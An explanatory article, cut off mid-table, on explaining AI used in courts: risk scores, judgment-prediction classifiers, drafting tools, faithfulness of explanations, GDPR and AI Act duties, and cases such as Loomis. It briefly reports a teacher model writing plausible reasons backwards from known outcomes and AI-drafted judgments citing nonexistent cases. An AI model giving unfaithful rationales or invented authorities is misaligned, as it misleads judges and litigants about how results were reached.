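# Explaining AI used in legal decisions: what the law requires, and which tools describe a whole model

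## Legal uses of AI and the basic ideas of explanation

Courts, tribunals and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, predict how disputes will end and, more recently, draft legal documents. Most of these systems rely on statistical models, which are programs whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in past data. A person who loses a case can usually expect reasons, but even the people who built a model may not know why it produced a given number, label or paragraph of text. Researchers in explainable AI try to address this problem by describing what a model does and why it gave a particular output.

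### The systems a judge or lawyer may meet

Risk scores are calculated from a table of facts about a person. American judges consult one such score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when they decide whether to release someone before trial. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, the PSA combines nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearances. It estimates how likely the person is to miss court, to face a new arrest, or to face a new arrest for violence. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. Researchers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to choose the factors, but the result is a fixed, published points system, so a defence lawyer can recalculate the score. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Each locality writes its own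 table linking scores to release conditions, and the judge decides.

Outcome classifiers predict the result of a case from its text. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models predict a win, a loss or some other result from a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts in about 80 words. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, describe an earlier project on the same tribunal that predicted one overall result for each of 14,582 cases. These are research systems, and their makers hope that such forecasts would help people decide whether to sue or settle.

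The newest legal use of AI is in language models that draft reasons for decisions. A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, which lets it write. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, a product that combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that the company's founder said court systems in ten states already use it, including the Michigan Supreme Court.

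Courts differ on how far judges may use AI. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it. Its earlier *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) holds judges personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and advises against using the public chatbots then available for legal analysis. Quebec's courts are stricter. They adopted joint guidelines after a newspaper reported that a judgment written with AI cited fake cases. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), the guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or draft reasons.

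### Classifiers, features and measures of success

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "win" and "loss". Many classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1 and then apply a cut-off. A feature is one input the model uses, such as a defendant's age, a yes/no fact about a dismissal, or the number of times a phrase occurs in a document. Training data are past cases with known outcomes, which a program uses to set the model's internal weights. Developers set other cases aside to test the trained model. Watson and colleagues trained their models on 32,030 claims, using outcomes that a language model had extracted from the judgments. They tested the models on 1,128 claims whose outcomes a human expert had recorded.

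Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 claims succeed, and that a classifier predicts 50 successes and is right about 30 of them. It then also predicts 40 of the 60 failures correctly, which makes its accuracy 70%. Its precision, the share of predicted successes that were real, is 30/50 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of real successes that it found, is 30/40 = 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

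F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 matters because a useless model can have high accuracy when one outcome dominates. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, collected 15,221 cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation and 1,573 in which it found none. A program that answered "violation" every time would be 91% accurate. Its F1 would be about 0.95 for violations and zero for non-violations, so the average, called macro-F1, would be only 0.48. The researchers therefore cut the violation cases to 1,573, and the classifier they trained on the balanced set reached an F1 of 0.77.

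A good F1 score does not show how a model reaches its answers. The tribunal judgments that Watson and colleagues used were written after the decision, so phrases such as "respondents failed to" can give away the result. The researchers trained a classifier on only 200 such phrases, 4% of those their best phrase-based model used, and it outperformed law PhD students who had read the same summaries. The list of phrases is rough. A language model compiled it, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with its sorting on only 53%. Still, a lawyer who saw only the F1 score would not know that a model could do so well from giveaways, or that a model retrained without those phrases did almost as well, which suggests that the texts also contain more useful signals. Feng, Li and Ng (2026) complain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that most research in the field concentrates on raising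 scores on standard datasets.

### Who needs an explanation

A judge who receives a score has to decide how much weight to give it in the case. That depends on which facts produced the score, whether they are correct and legally relevant, and how often the tool errs on similar cases. Text drafted by AI raises the same questions, but they are harder to notice. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters, in an article republished by LAist, that they feared courts would treat the tool's analysis as a reference point and then get stuck to it.

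The losing party wants to know why they lost and whether any of it is open to challenge. A criminal record may contain someone else's conviction, or a summary may leave out the crucial letter. For the PSA, APPR advises jurisdictions to give the individual score to the person charged as well as to the judge and both sides' lawyers. With a drafting tool, the party may not even know there is something to ask about. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI wrote a document entirely, and both refused to say whether plaintiffs know of the testing. (The Los Angeles court says it tests on motions that judges have already decided, though its contract permits live cases.)

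Before a decision, lawyers want to know what result is likely and what further evidence would change it. Afterwards, they want grounds to challenge the decision. An appeal court is concerned more narrowly with whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the decision, and whether the law permits them.

Auditors, who may be regulators, academics or court staff, look across many cases for patterns that can't be seen in a single case. For example, an analysis of COMPAS, another American risk score, found that it was more likely to label Black people as at risk of committing further crimes than white people with a similar record.

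These different needs reflect a dispute about what an explanation should explain. *Explainable NLLP*, a survey of natural legal language processing by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, distinguishes a "legal explanation", which justifies the outcome in law, from a "model explanation", which describes how the model arrived at its output. Some scholars hold that only the legal outcome needs explaining, since it binds the parties. *Explainable NLLP* argues that how the model reached its output matters too, because bias would show there. This seems right wherever the output had any influence. A judge can write impeccable legal reasons for a result towards which a biased score had pushed them, and those reasons alone would never reveal the bias.

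### Kinds of explanation

A whole-model explanation describes how a model behaves across all the cases it may receive, while a single-case explanation describes why the model gave one case its output. For the employment classifier, a whole-model explanation could be a list of the phrases that push predictions towards a win across all claims, which is mostly what the auditor needs. A dismissed worker mostly needs a single-case explanation, which would pick out the phrases in their own summary that moved their prediction.

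An interpretable model is one whose working a person can read and check, like the PSA's points system. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually because nobody can read the model directly. The human rights classifier of Namazov and colleagues is a neural network, and a lawyer would learn nothing from inspecting its internal weights. The researchers therefore ran additional programs to select passages of each case, called rationales, as the apparent basis for the prediction.

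Post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) showed this with hospital notes in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*. They used an interpretable model, so they knew which terms had driven its prediction for one patient. One popular post-hoc method recovered those terms almost exactly, while another got only two of them right. Resck and colleagues reviewed 40 works on legal text and found few explanations of a whole model. All of these were for models that were already interpretable, and none were post-hoc.

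Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Namazov and colleagues measured both. To test faithfulness, they checked whether the classifier stayed confident when shown only the selected passages, and whether its confidence fell when those passages were deleted. Their best method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these two tests, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for passages chosen at random. A legal expert then read the passages from ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. In seven of the ten, the expert judged that the passages neither supported that finding nor gave enough information to reach it. For a second method, the expert judged this to be true in nine. Many of the passages were fragments, such as "stated that, based". One expert and ten cases make a small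 sample, and a further faithfulness test ranked the methods differently, but the classifier's basis for its decisions clearly differed from a lawyer's.

The opposite failure, a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the result was reached, is more dangerous in a courtroom because it is harder to notice. *JPO* (2026) describes a language model that predicts criminal sentences and writes out its reasoning. It was trained partly on example reasons written by a "teacher" model, which was given each case and the real judgment. In early experiments the teacher worked backwards from the known result, producing plausible reasons that had played no part in reaching it. The researchers then made the teacher reason forwards from the facts. As a check, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change, and the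 researchers counted how often the model's answer changed to match. Models trained on the forward reasoning did markedly better.

According to *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), an unfaithful explanation can look principled while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns. Learned Hand compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, KFI AM 640 reports. This should help a judge catch invented cases, but it does not remove the risk of an unfaithful explanation, because a draft may cite real authority in every line and still reach its conclusion for some other reason.

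### An invented tribunal model

A small invented example makes these ideas easier to test. Imagine a tribunal that uses a model to score each claimant's chance of success from two features. The first, L, is the number of pages in the claimant's written statement, which can be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, all equally common. The other is whether the claimant has a lawyer. Half of claimants do, independently of L, so long statements are no more common among people with lawyers than among people without. The model computes:

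- with a lawyer: score = 0.30 + 0.05L
- without a lawyer: score = 0.70 − 0.05L

If two claimants each file eight pages, the one with a lawyer scores 0.30 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.70, and the one without a lawyer scores 0.70 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.30.

A tribunal may not decide a case on page counts or legal representation. In a disability discrimination claim, as Xie and colleagues set out, the claimant must prove that they were an employee, that they have a disability and that they faced discrimination. Page counts and legal representation might accompany success in past cases, perhaps because lawyers turn weak claims away, but the formula does not show that hiring a lawyer would improve anyone's prospects. Naylor and colleagues caution that explanations of a model give insight into how the model works, but not into cause and effect in the world outside it.

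The model is interpretable, so anyone can check an explanation of it against the formula. The faithful explanation for the claimant who scored 0.30 is that they wrote eight pages and had no lawyer. A tribunal could not give that in a judgment as its reason for dismissing the claim.

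## What the law requires to be explained

### Why courts give reasons

Courts in most legal systems have to give reasons for their decisions. South Africa's Constitutional Court explained why in *Mphahlele v First National Bank* (1999). Reasons show the parties and the public why a case was decided as it was. They curb arbitrary decisions, because a judge who has to write out a justification may find that there isn't one. They help the losing party decide whether to appeal, and let the appeal court check the result. They also guide people in similar disputes, who can expect courts to treat like cases alike.

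In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to a fair trial obliges courts to give reasons, but not to answer every argument. How much detail they must give depends on the kind of decision. Spain lost because its court had ignored the argument that the claim was out of time, which could have decided the case.

Nobody can be sure that a judge's written reasons are the real ones. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, admitted in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he waited for a hunch and looked for the justification afterwards. This does not make it unfair to demand more of a model, because the duty to give reasons does not depend on judges having perfect insight into their own minds. A judge who cannot find a lawful justification for a hunch has to give it up, and any justification the judge does give can be tested on appeal. Neither check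 applies to a model's score unless a person adopts the score and justifies it.

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, goes further and argues that giving reasons is part of what makes an act judicial (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power*, 2026). In his view, a court can bind the parties only because a human judge has written a justification for their particular case and can defend it. He holds that a statistical system cannot supply such a justification, however accurate it is, because its outputs are correlations. This seems right about a risk score or a predicted outcome, but it is less clear for a language model that drafts several pages about the facts of one case, all of which might be correct. The argument against using such a model has to rest on the requirement that a human write the reasons, and it is debatable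 whether a judge who signs a good draft without much thought has met that requirement.

### Causes, justifications and general disclosure

In debates about AI in court, people use "explanation" to mean at least three things, and they often switch between them. Suppose the tribunal with the invented model dismisses a disability discrimination claim from someone who had no lawyer and filed eight pages.

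The page count and the lack of a lawyer caused the model's output. The legal justification for the decision might be that the claimant failed to prove a disability. General disclosure describes the system without mentioning this claimant. For example, a notice on the tribunal's website might list the two features, name the supplier and report how often the tool is wrong.

General disclosure can include an explanation of the whole model, but it often contains much less. The notice could be accurate and still omit that long statements raise the scores of people with lawyers and lower everyone else's. Even complete disclosure does not establish that a decision is justified. For example, anyone can recalculate a score on the PSA, the pretrial risk tool with published points, but knowing exactly why a defendant scored highly does not justify detaining them.

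### Data protection law and the right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the best-developed right to learn what caused an output. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

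Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation mentions an "explanation" of the decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and academics argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to one.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and gave her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled that this was not meaningful information, but the city authority responsible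 for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the EU court what the company had to hand over.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The company must provide this even if the system is complex. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot properly do without knowing what led to it. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that the person must also be able to understand how the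 company used the data. The English judgment lacks those words at the equivalent point, though "procedure and principles" means much the same thing.

The most important word in the ruling is "actually", which on a natural reading makes faithfulness a legal requirement. "Equal weighting" does not explain the refusal if some other calculation led to it, even though the phrase is easy to follow and sounds fair. The court held that, if the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

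The court also suggested that a national court might find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, a kind of single-case explanation. For example, the tribunal claimant who scored 0.30 could learn that they would have scored 0.70 with a lawyer and the same eight pages.

CK still had no easy way to check what the company told her. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the value the company assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court believed only this would let anyone verify the explanation. The EU court did not adopt the list. It pointed to CK's separate right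 to check that her personal data are correct. That right would help her with a wrong date of birth but not with a false account of the weights.

The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The EU court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court must balance the interests case by case. A regulator or judge who has the real formula can also test the company's explanation against it.

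It is uncertain how much of this applies in court. A decision is not solely automated when a judge considers a score before deciding. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) established that a credit agency's score can itself be the decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an essay on the right to explanation, this applies when the lender gives the score a determining role. By analogy, a tribunal that followed its model almost every time might come under Article 22, though a court could easily distinguish a judge from a lender. Article 23 also allows governments to restrict access rights by law to protect judicial independence. Most processing by criminal justice authorities is covered by a separate 2016 directive instead of the GDPR, and that directive's right of access does not extend to the logic involved.

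Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer frame the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states then left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22, any new wording could alter who can demand an explanation, so lawyers should check the current text.

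### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, also applies where a human makes the decision with a system's help. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 8 includes systems that judicial authorities use to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular set of facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

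A drafting tool like Learned Hand, which the Los Angeles court is testing, would almost certainly qualify as high-risk if a European court used it. Transcription software would not qualify. A model that a lawyer uses to predict a client's chances would not qualify either, because the lawyer is not a judicial authority. Developers of legal research tools may try to rely on an exemption in Article 6 for narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft in August 2026, when Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reviewed the new rules.

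Articles 13 and 14 protect the people who use a high-risk system, but give no rights to the party who loses the case. Under Article 13, the provider that develops the system must make it transparent enough for the deployer, here the court, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any technical means it has of explaining its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output when necessary, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

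Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision it made about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

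This is broader than the GDPR right in one way, because it covers a judge who used a score and then made up their own mind. It may be narrower in another, because the "main elements of the decision" could mean only the judge's own reasons. A court that had written a proper judgment would then have to add only an account of what the tool contributed, and might never have to explain why the tool produced its output. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

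The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delay Articles 13 and 14 for court systems until 2 December 2027 but don't change their wording. If a system is already in use by then, the Act will generally apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A court that adopts a drafting tool in autumn 2027 and leaves it largely unaltered could therefore have almost three years before any of these duties bind it.

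Article 86's position is less clear. It belongs to a different chapter, and the amendment did not move its date, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the provision that classifies court systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. So probably nobody can use the right against a court before then. A claimant's lawyer could reasonably argue the opposite, since Annex III already lists the systems and Parliament and the member states chose not to postpone the article.

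### Loomis and FJL v TGO

American law has been more permissive. *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, concerned the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Because the company that made COMPAS treated the tool's weights as a trade secret, neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how it calculated the scores.

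Loomis argued that this breached his right to due process because he could not test the accuracy of the information behind his sentence. The court disagreed. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. It did set conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must identify other factors that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry these warnings:

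- The company keeps the weights secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.
- The company did not develop COMPAS for sentencing.

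These warnings are general and mostly disclose what nobody knows. Loomis could not learn from them why he scored as he did, or from checking the inputs. A claimant in the invented tribunal can likewise confirm that they filed eight pages without knowing that the pages counted against them. It is also unclear what a judge should do with the warnings, other than trust the score a little less. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

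CK won the right to a fuller explanation of a decision about a €10 phone contract than Loomis could get of his six-year prison sentence. But a European defendant might not learn much more than Loomis did, because data protection law has a gap for criminal cases and the relevant rules in the AI Act do not apply yet.

In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), the reasons were available in full, but it was doubtful whether the judge had produced them. A divorced father wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school. An acting judge ordered that they stay where they were and then, in a second judgment, ordered that this take effect while the father tried to appeal. The father's lawyers found faulty authorities in the second judgment. The appeal judgment lists twelve, including quotations combined from different cases and a case called "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA" that does not exist.

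Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order on the facts and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She did not find that the acting judge had used AI, although she thought this was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. In her view, a judge may use AI to summarise, do research or help with drafting, as long as the judge verifies its work, but AI may not decide the case. If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. Her opinion does not bind later courts, because she wrote only for herself and about facts that she did not find.

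Judge Opperman also wrote that the conclusions in a judgment have to be the judge's own and cannot come from a process that hides their origin. This comes close to a faithfulness requirement for judicial reasons. It is stricter than *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence partly because it had other grounds, even though the score was unexplained.

Such a requirement is hard to enforce. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, a commentary from a South African law firm, notes that the errors were discovered only because the father's legal team checked the citations. It expresses doubt that anyone could enforce the right in practice. If all the acting judge's authorities had been real, probably nobody would have asked who chose them. India's Supreme Court has adopted a rule that is easier to apply. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank* (2026), which Judge Opperman quotes,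 it held that a decision relying on invented AI material is no decision at all, whether or not the material affected the result. In South Africa, lawyers for both sides accepted that the acting judge's order was valid. Judge Opperman therefore reconsidered the question using real authorities, reached the same result and referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers.

### Who can demand which explanation

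The table shows what each duty requires and who benefits from it. In the GDPR rows, the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data.

| Duty | Kind of explanation | Who owes it to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Legal justification of one decision; not normally an explanation of a model | The court, to the parties, the appeal court and the public | In force |
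| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Mainly whole-model: the logic of automated decisions and their likely consequences | The controller, to people whose data it obtains | In force |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Single-case: the procedure and principles actually applied | The controller, to the person who asks | In force |
| AI Act Article 13 | Mainly whole-model, with help in interpreting outputs | The provider, to the court that uses the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
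| AI Act Article 14 | Both: the system's limits and the meaning of a particular output | The provider and the court, to the person overseeing the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Single-case: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The court, to the person affected | Formally in force, but probably without effect until December 2027 |
| *State v. Loomis* | General warnings, with no account of how the model works | The authors of the sentencing report, to the judge | In force in Wisconsin |

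Under these rules, the losing party has rights to explanations of individual decisions and little else. That is a problem if the complaint is bias, which may show only across many cases. Regulators can investigate, and under the amended Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation when they need it for their work. A litigant who suspects a pattern of bias has to persuade one of them to look into it.

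### Do technical explanations satisfy these rules only on paper?

Some scholars doubt that current techniques can provide the explanations the law promises. SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reviewed the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI and found that most of it does not. Łukasz Górski argues that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany conclude that the most popular methods are mathematically unable to show people whether the decision about them was wrong.

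An informal argument makes the last claim plausible. A post-hoc method uses only the model and its inputs, so it has no access to the law or to what happened. Suppose two claimants have the same inputs because neither has a lawyer and each filed eight pages. An employer dismissed one for having a disability and the other for stealing. Both score 0.30 and receive the same explanation, so the explanation cannot reveal that the model was wrong about one of them.

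This is a good objection to anyone who offers a model explanation as the justification for a decision. But the GDPR requires information that helps people contest the decision, not a justification of it, and a faithful explanation can provide that information. A claimant who learns that their score came from a page count and the lack of a lawyer still doesn't know whether they deserved to win, but they have a strong ground of appeal if the tribunal relied on the score.

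The critics have a stronger case where an organisation can choose what to reveal. Suppose the tribunal treats any score above 0.5 as a likely win. The claimant who scored 0.30 could have passed that mark by cutting their statement to two pages, which gives 0.70 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.60, or by keeping all eight pages and having a lawyer, which gives 0.70. Both counterfactuals are true, and the EU court's suggestion does not specify which one to give. A cautious administrator would mention the pages. The claimant would then conclude that they wrote too much, and might never learn that the model treats people without lawyers differently. The judgment limits this selective disclosure, because the claimant must be able to understand which of their data the system used. But a list of inputs with a convenient counterfactual might still be accepted as compliance.

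An unfaithful explanation is worse, because it may satisfy everyone involved. A patient given the worse of the two hospital explanations that Naylor and colleagues compared would have had no reason to doubt it. CK had reason to doubt hers only because the company had shown her a good score and the operator had turned her down anyway.

The rules have some force, but when nobody checks, an organisation can get away with complying largely on paper. Checking is easiest when anyone can recalculate the result, which is one argument for interpretable models. Otherwise, a regulator or court has to obtain the real model and compare it with the explanation. Since C-203/22, a company that claims trade secrecy has to hand over the material it wants to protect to the regulator or court, but it may never face that demand if it gives a tidy, false explanation instead, because the person who receives the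 explanation has no reason to complain.

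## Classifiers that work directly on the words of a case

The PSA needs someone to collect nine facts about the defendant before it can produce a score. A raw-text classifier doesn't need this step because it sorts documents using their words alone, with few or no features designed by experts. A developer can train one on thousands of judgments without asking a lawyer what matters in any of them. However, its features are words and phrases instead of legally meaningful facts, and any explanation of the model has to start from these words and phrases.

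### How text becomes numbers

A classifier works with numbers, so a developer first has to convert each document into a list of numbers. The oldest method is to count words. Each different word in the collection becomes a feature, and its value is the number of times the word occurs in the document. Researchers call this a bag of words because it keeps the words but discards their order. "Police beat the applicant" and "the applicant beat police" therefore produce identical counts, even though they mean different things.

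Counting short phrases preserves some of the word order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. "Police beat the applicant" contains the two-word n-grams "police beat", "beat the" and "the applicant", while "The applicant beat police" contains "the applicant", "applicant beat" and "beat police". Developers rarely use phrases of more than four or five words, because longer ones seldom occur in more than one case.

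Raw counts favour words that occur everywhere. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by giving rarer terms a larger multiplier. One common version is:

TF-IDF = (count of the term in the document / words in the document) × (ln(D / d) + 1)

Here D is the number of documents in the collection, d is the number that contain the term, and ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a collection might consist of two sentences, "Police beat the applicant" and "Police questioned the applicant". Each word makes up a quarter of its sentence. "Police", "the" and "applicant" occur in both sentences, so their multiplier is ln(2/2) + 1 = 1. "Beat" and "questioned" occur in one sentence each, so their multiplier is ln(2/1) + 1 ≈ 1.69.

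| Term | Sentences containing it | Multiplier | Value in "Police beat the applicant" | Value in "Police questioned the applicant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| applicant | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| beat | 1 | 1.69 | 0.42 | 0 |
| questioned | 1 | 1.69 | 0 | 0.42 |

The word that distinguishes each sentence now has the largest value. The effect is stronger in a collection of 10,000 judgments, where a word found in only ten gets a multiplier of about 7.9. But a rare word, such as the name of a small village, would get a large multiplier even if it had no legal importance.

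A developer can also merge n-grams into topics, which are groups of terms that tend to occur in the same cases. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) took the 2,000 most frequent n-grams in each of three sets of cases. A program used cosine similarity to compare how the n-grams were spread across the cases, and sorted them into 30 topics per set. One topic included "prison", "detainee", "food" and "overcrowding", and the researchers labelled it "Detention conditions". Thirty topics are much easier to read than 2,000 n-grams, but the labels are the researchers' interpretation. The "Detention conditions" topic also included "well", "regard" and "good".

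Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, represent text differently. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. It then recalculates each token's embedding several times, using the embeddings of the tokens around it. "Beat" therefore has a different embedding in "police beat the applicant" than in "the applicant beat police". Finally, the transformer combines the results into one embedding for the document and computes a score from it.

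Many transformers can take only a limited amount of text. BERT, a widely used one, accepts up to 512 tokens, and most judgments are far longer. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues used a version called H-BERT, which processes each numbered fact of a case separately and then combines them. Their model used at most 128 tokens from each of the first eight facts. A decisive letter mentioned only in the ninth fact could not affect the prediction, and a lawyer would want to know that before reading any explanation of the model.

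### Word weights as a whole-model explanation

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x values are the document's features, such as its TF-IDF values. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A positive score might mean "violation" and a negative one "no violation". Many of the classifiers used on legal text are linear support vector machines (SVMs). Training an SVM involves searching for the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes of training cases.

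Suppose training gave "beat" a weight of 4, "questioned" −1, "police" 0.8 and the other two words zero, with b = −0.5. "Police beat the applicant" would then score 4 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.5 ≈ 1.4, so the classifier would predict a violation. "Police questioned the applicant" would score −1 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.5 ≈ −0.7, so it would predict no violation.

The list of weights, together with the constant and the TF-IDF multipliers, explains the whole model exactly. These numbers are the model, so anyone who has them can recalculate every prediction, and nobody has to test whether the explanation is faithful. They also explain each individual prediction exactly, since a word's contribution is its weight times its value in that case.

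A transformer has no such list. None of its many weights gives "beat" a fixed effect on the score, and the same word can raise the score in one case and lower it in another, depending on the text around it. The last step may be a weighted sum, but it adds up positions in an embedding, and no one can look up what position 212 stands for. Listing the words that matter to a transformer therefore requires a post-hoc method, which may describe the model incorrectly.

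### The early human rights classifiers

The European Court of Human Rights attracted researchers because it publishes its judgments online in a standard layout. The study by Aletras and colleagues covered 584 cases under three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights: Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half the cases for each article, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their best linear SVM, which combined topics with n-grams from the section of the judgment that sets out the circumstances of the case, had an average accuracy of 79%.

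N-grams from that section alone gave 76%, while those from the section containing the legal arguments gave only 62%. The researchers cautiously took this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. The evidence for that is weak, partly because many of the cases had no legal section. The Court had declared them inadmissible, meaning it refused to examine them. The Court also writes the account of the circumstances itself, and the researchers acknowledged that it might shape that account to fit the result.

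The weights are more interesting than the accuracy. For Article 3, Aletras and colleagues list these topics as the strongest in each direction, with positive weights pointing towards a violation:

| Researchers' label | Some of the words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Positive state obligations | injury, protection, damage, failed | +13.5 |
| Detention conditions | prison, detainee, food, overcrowding | +11.7 |
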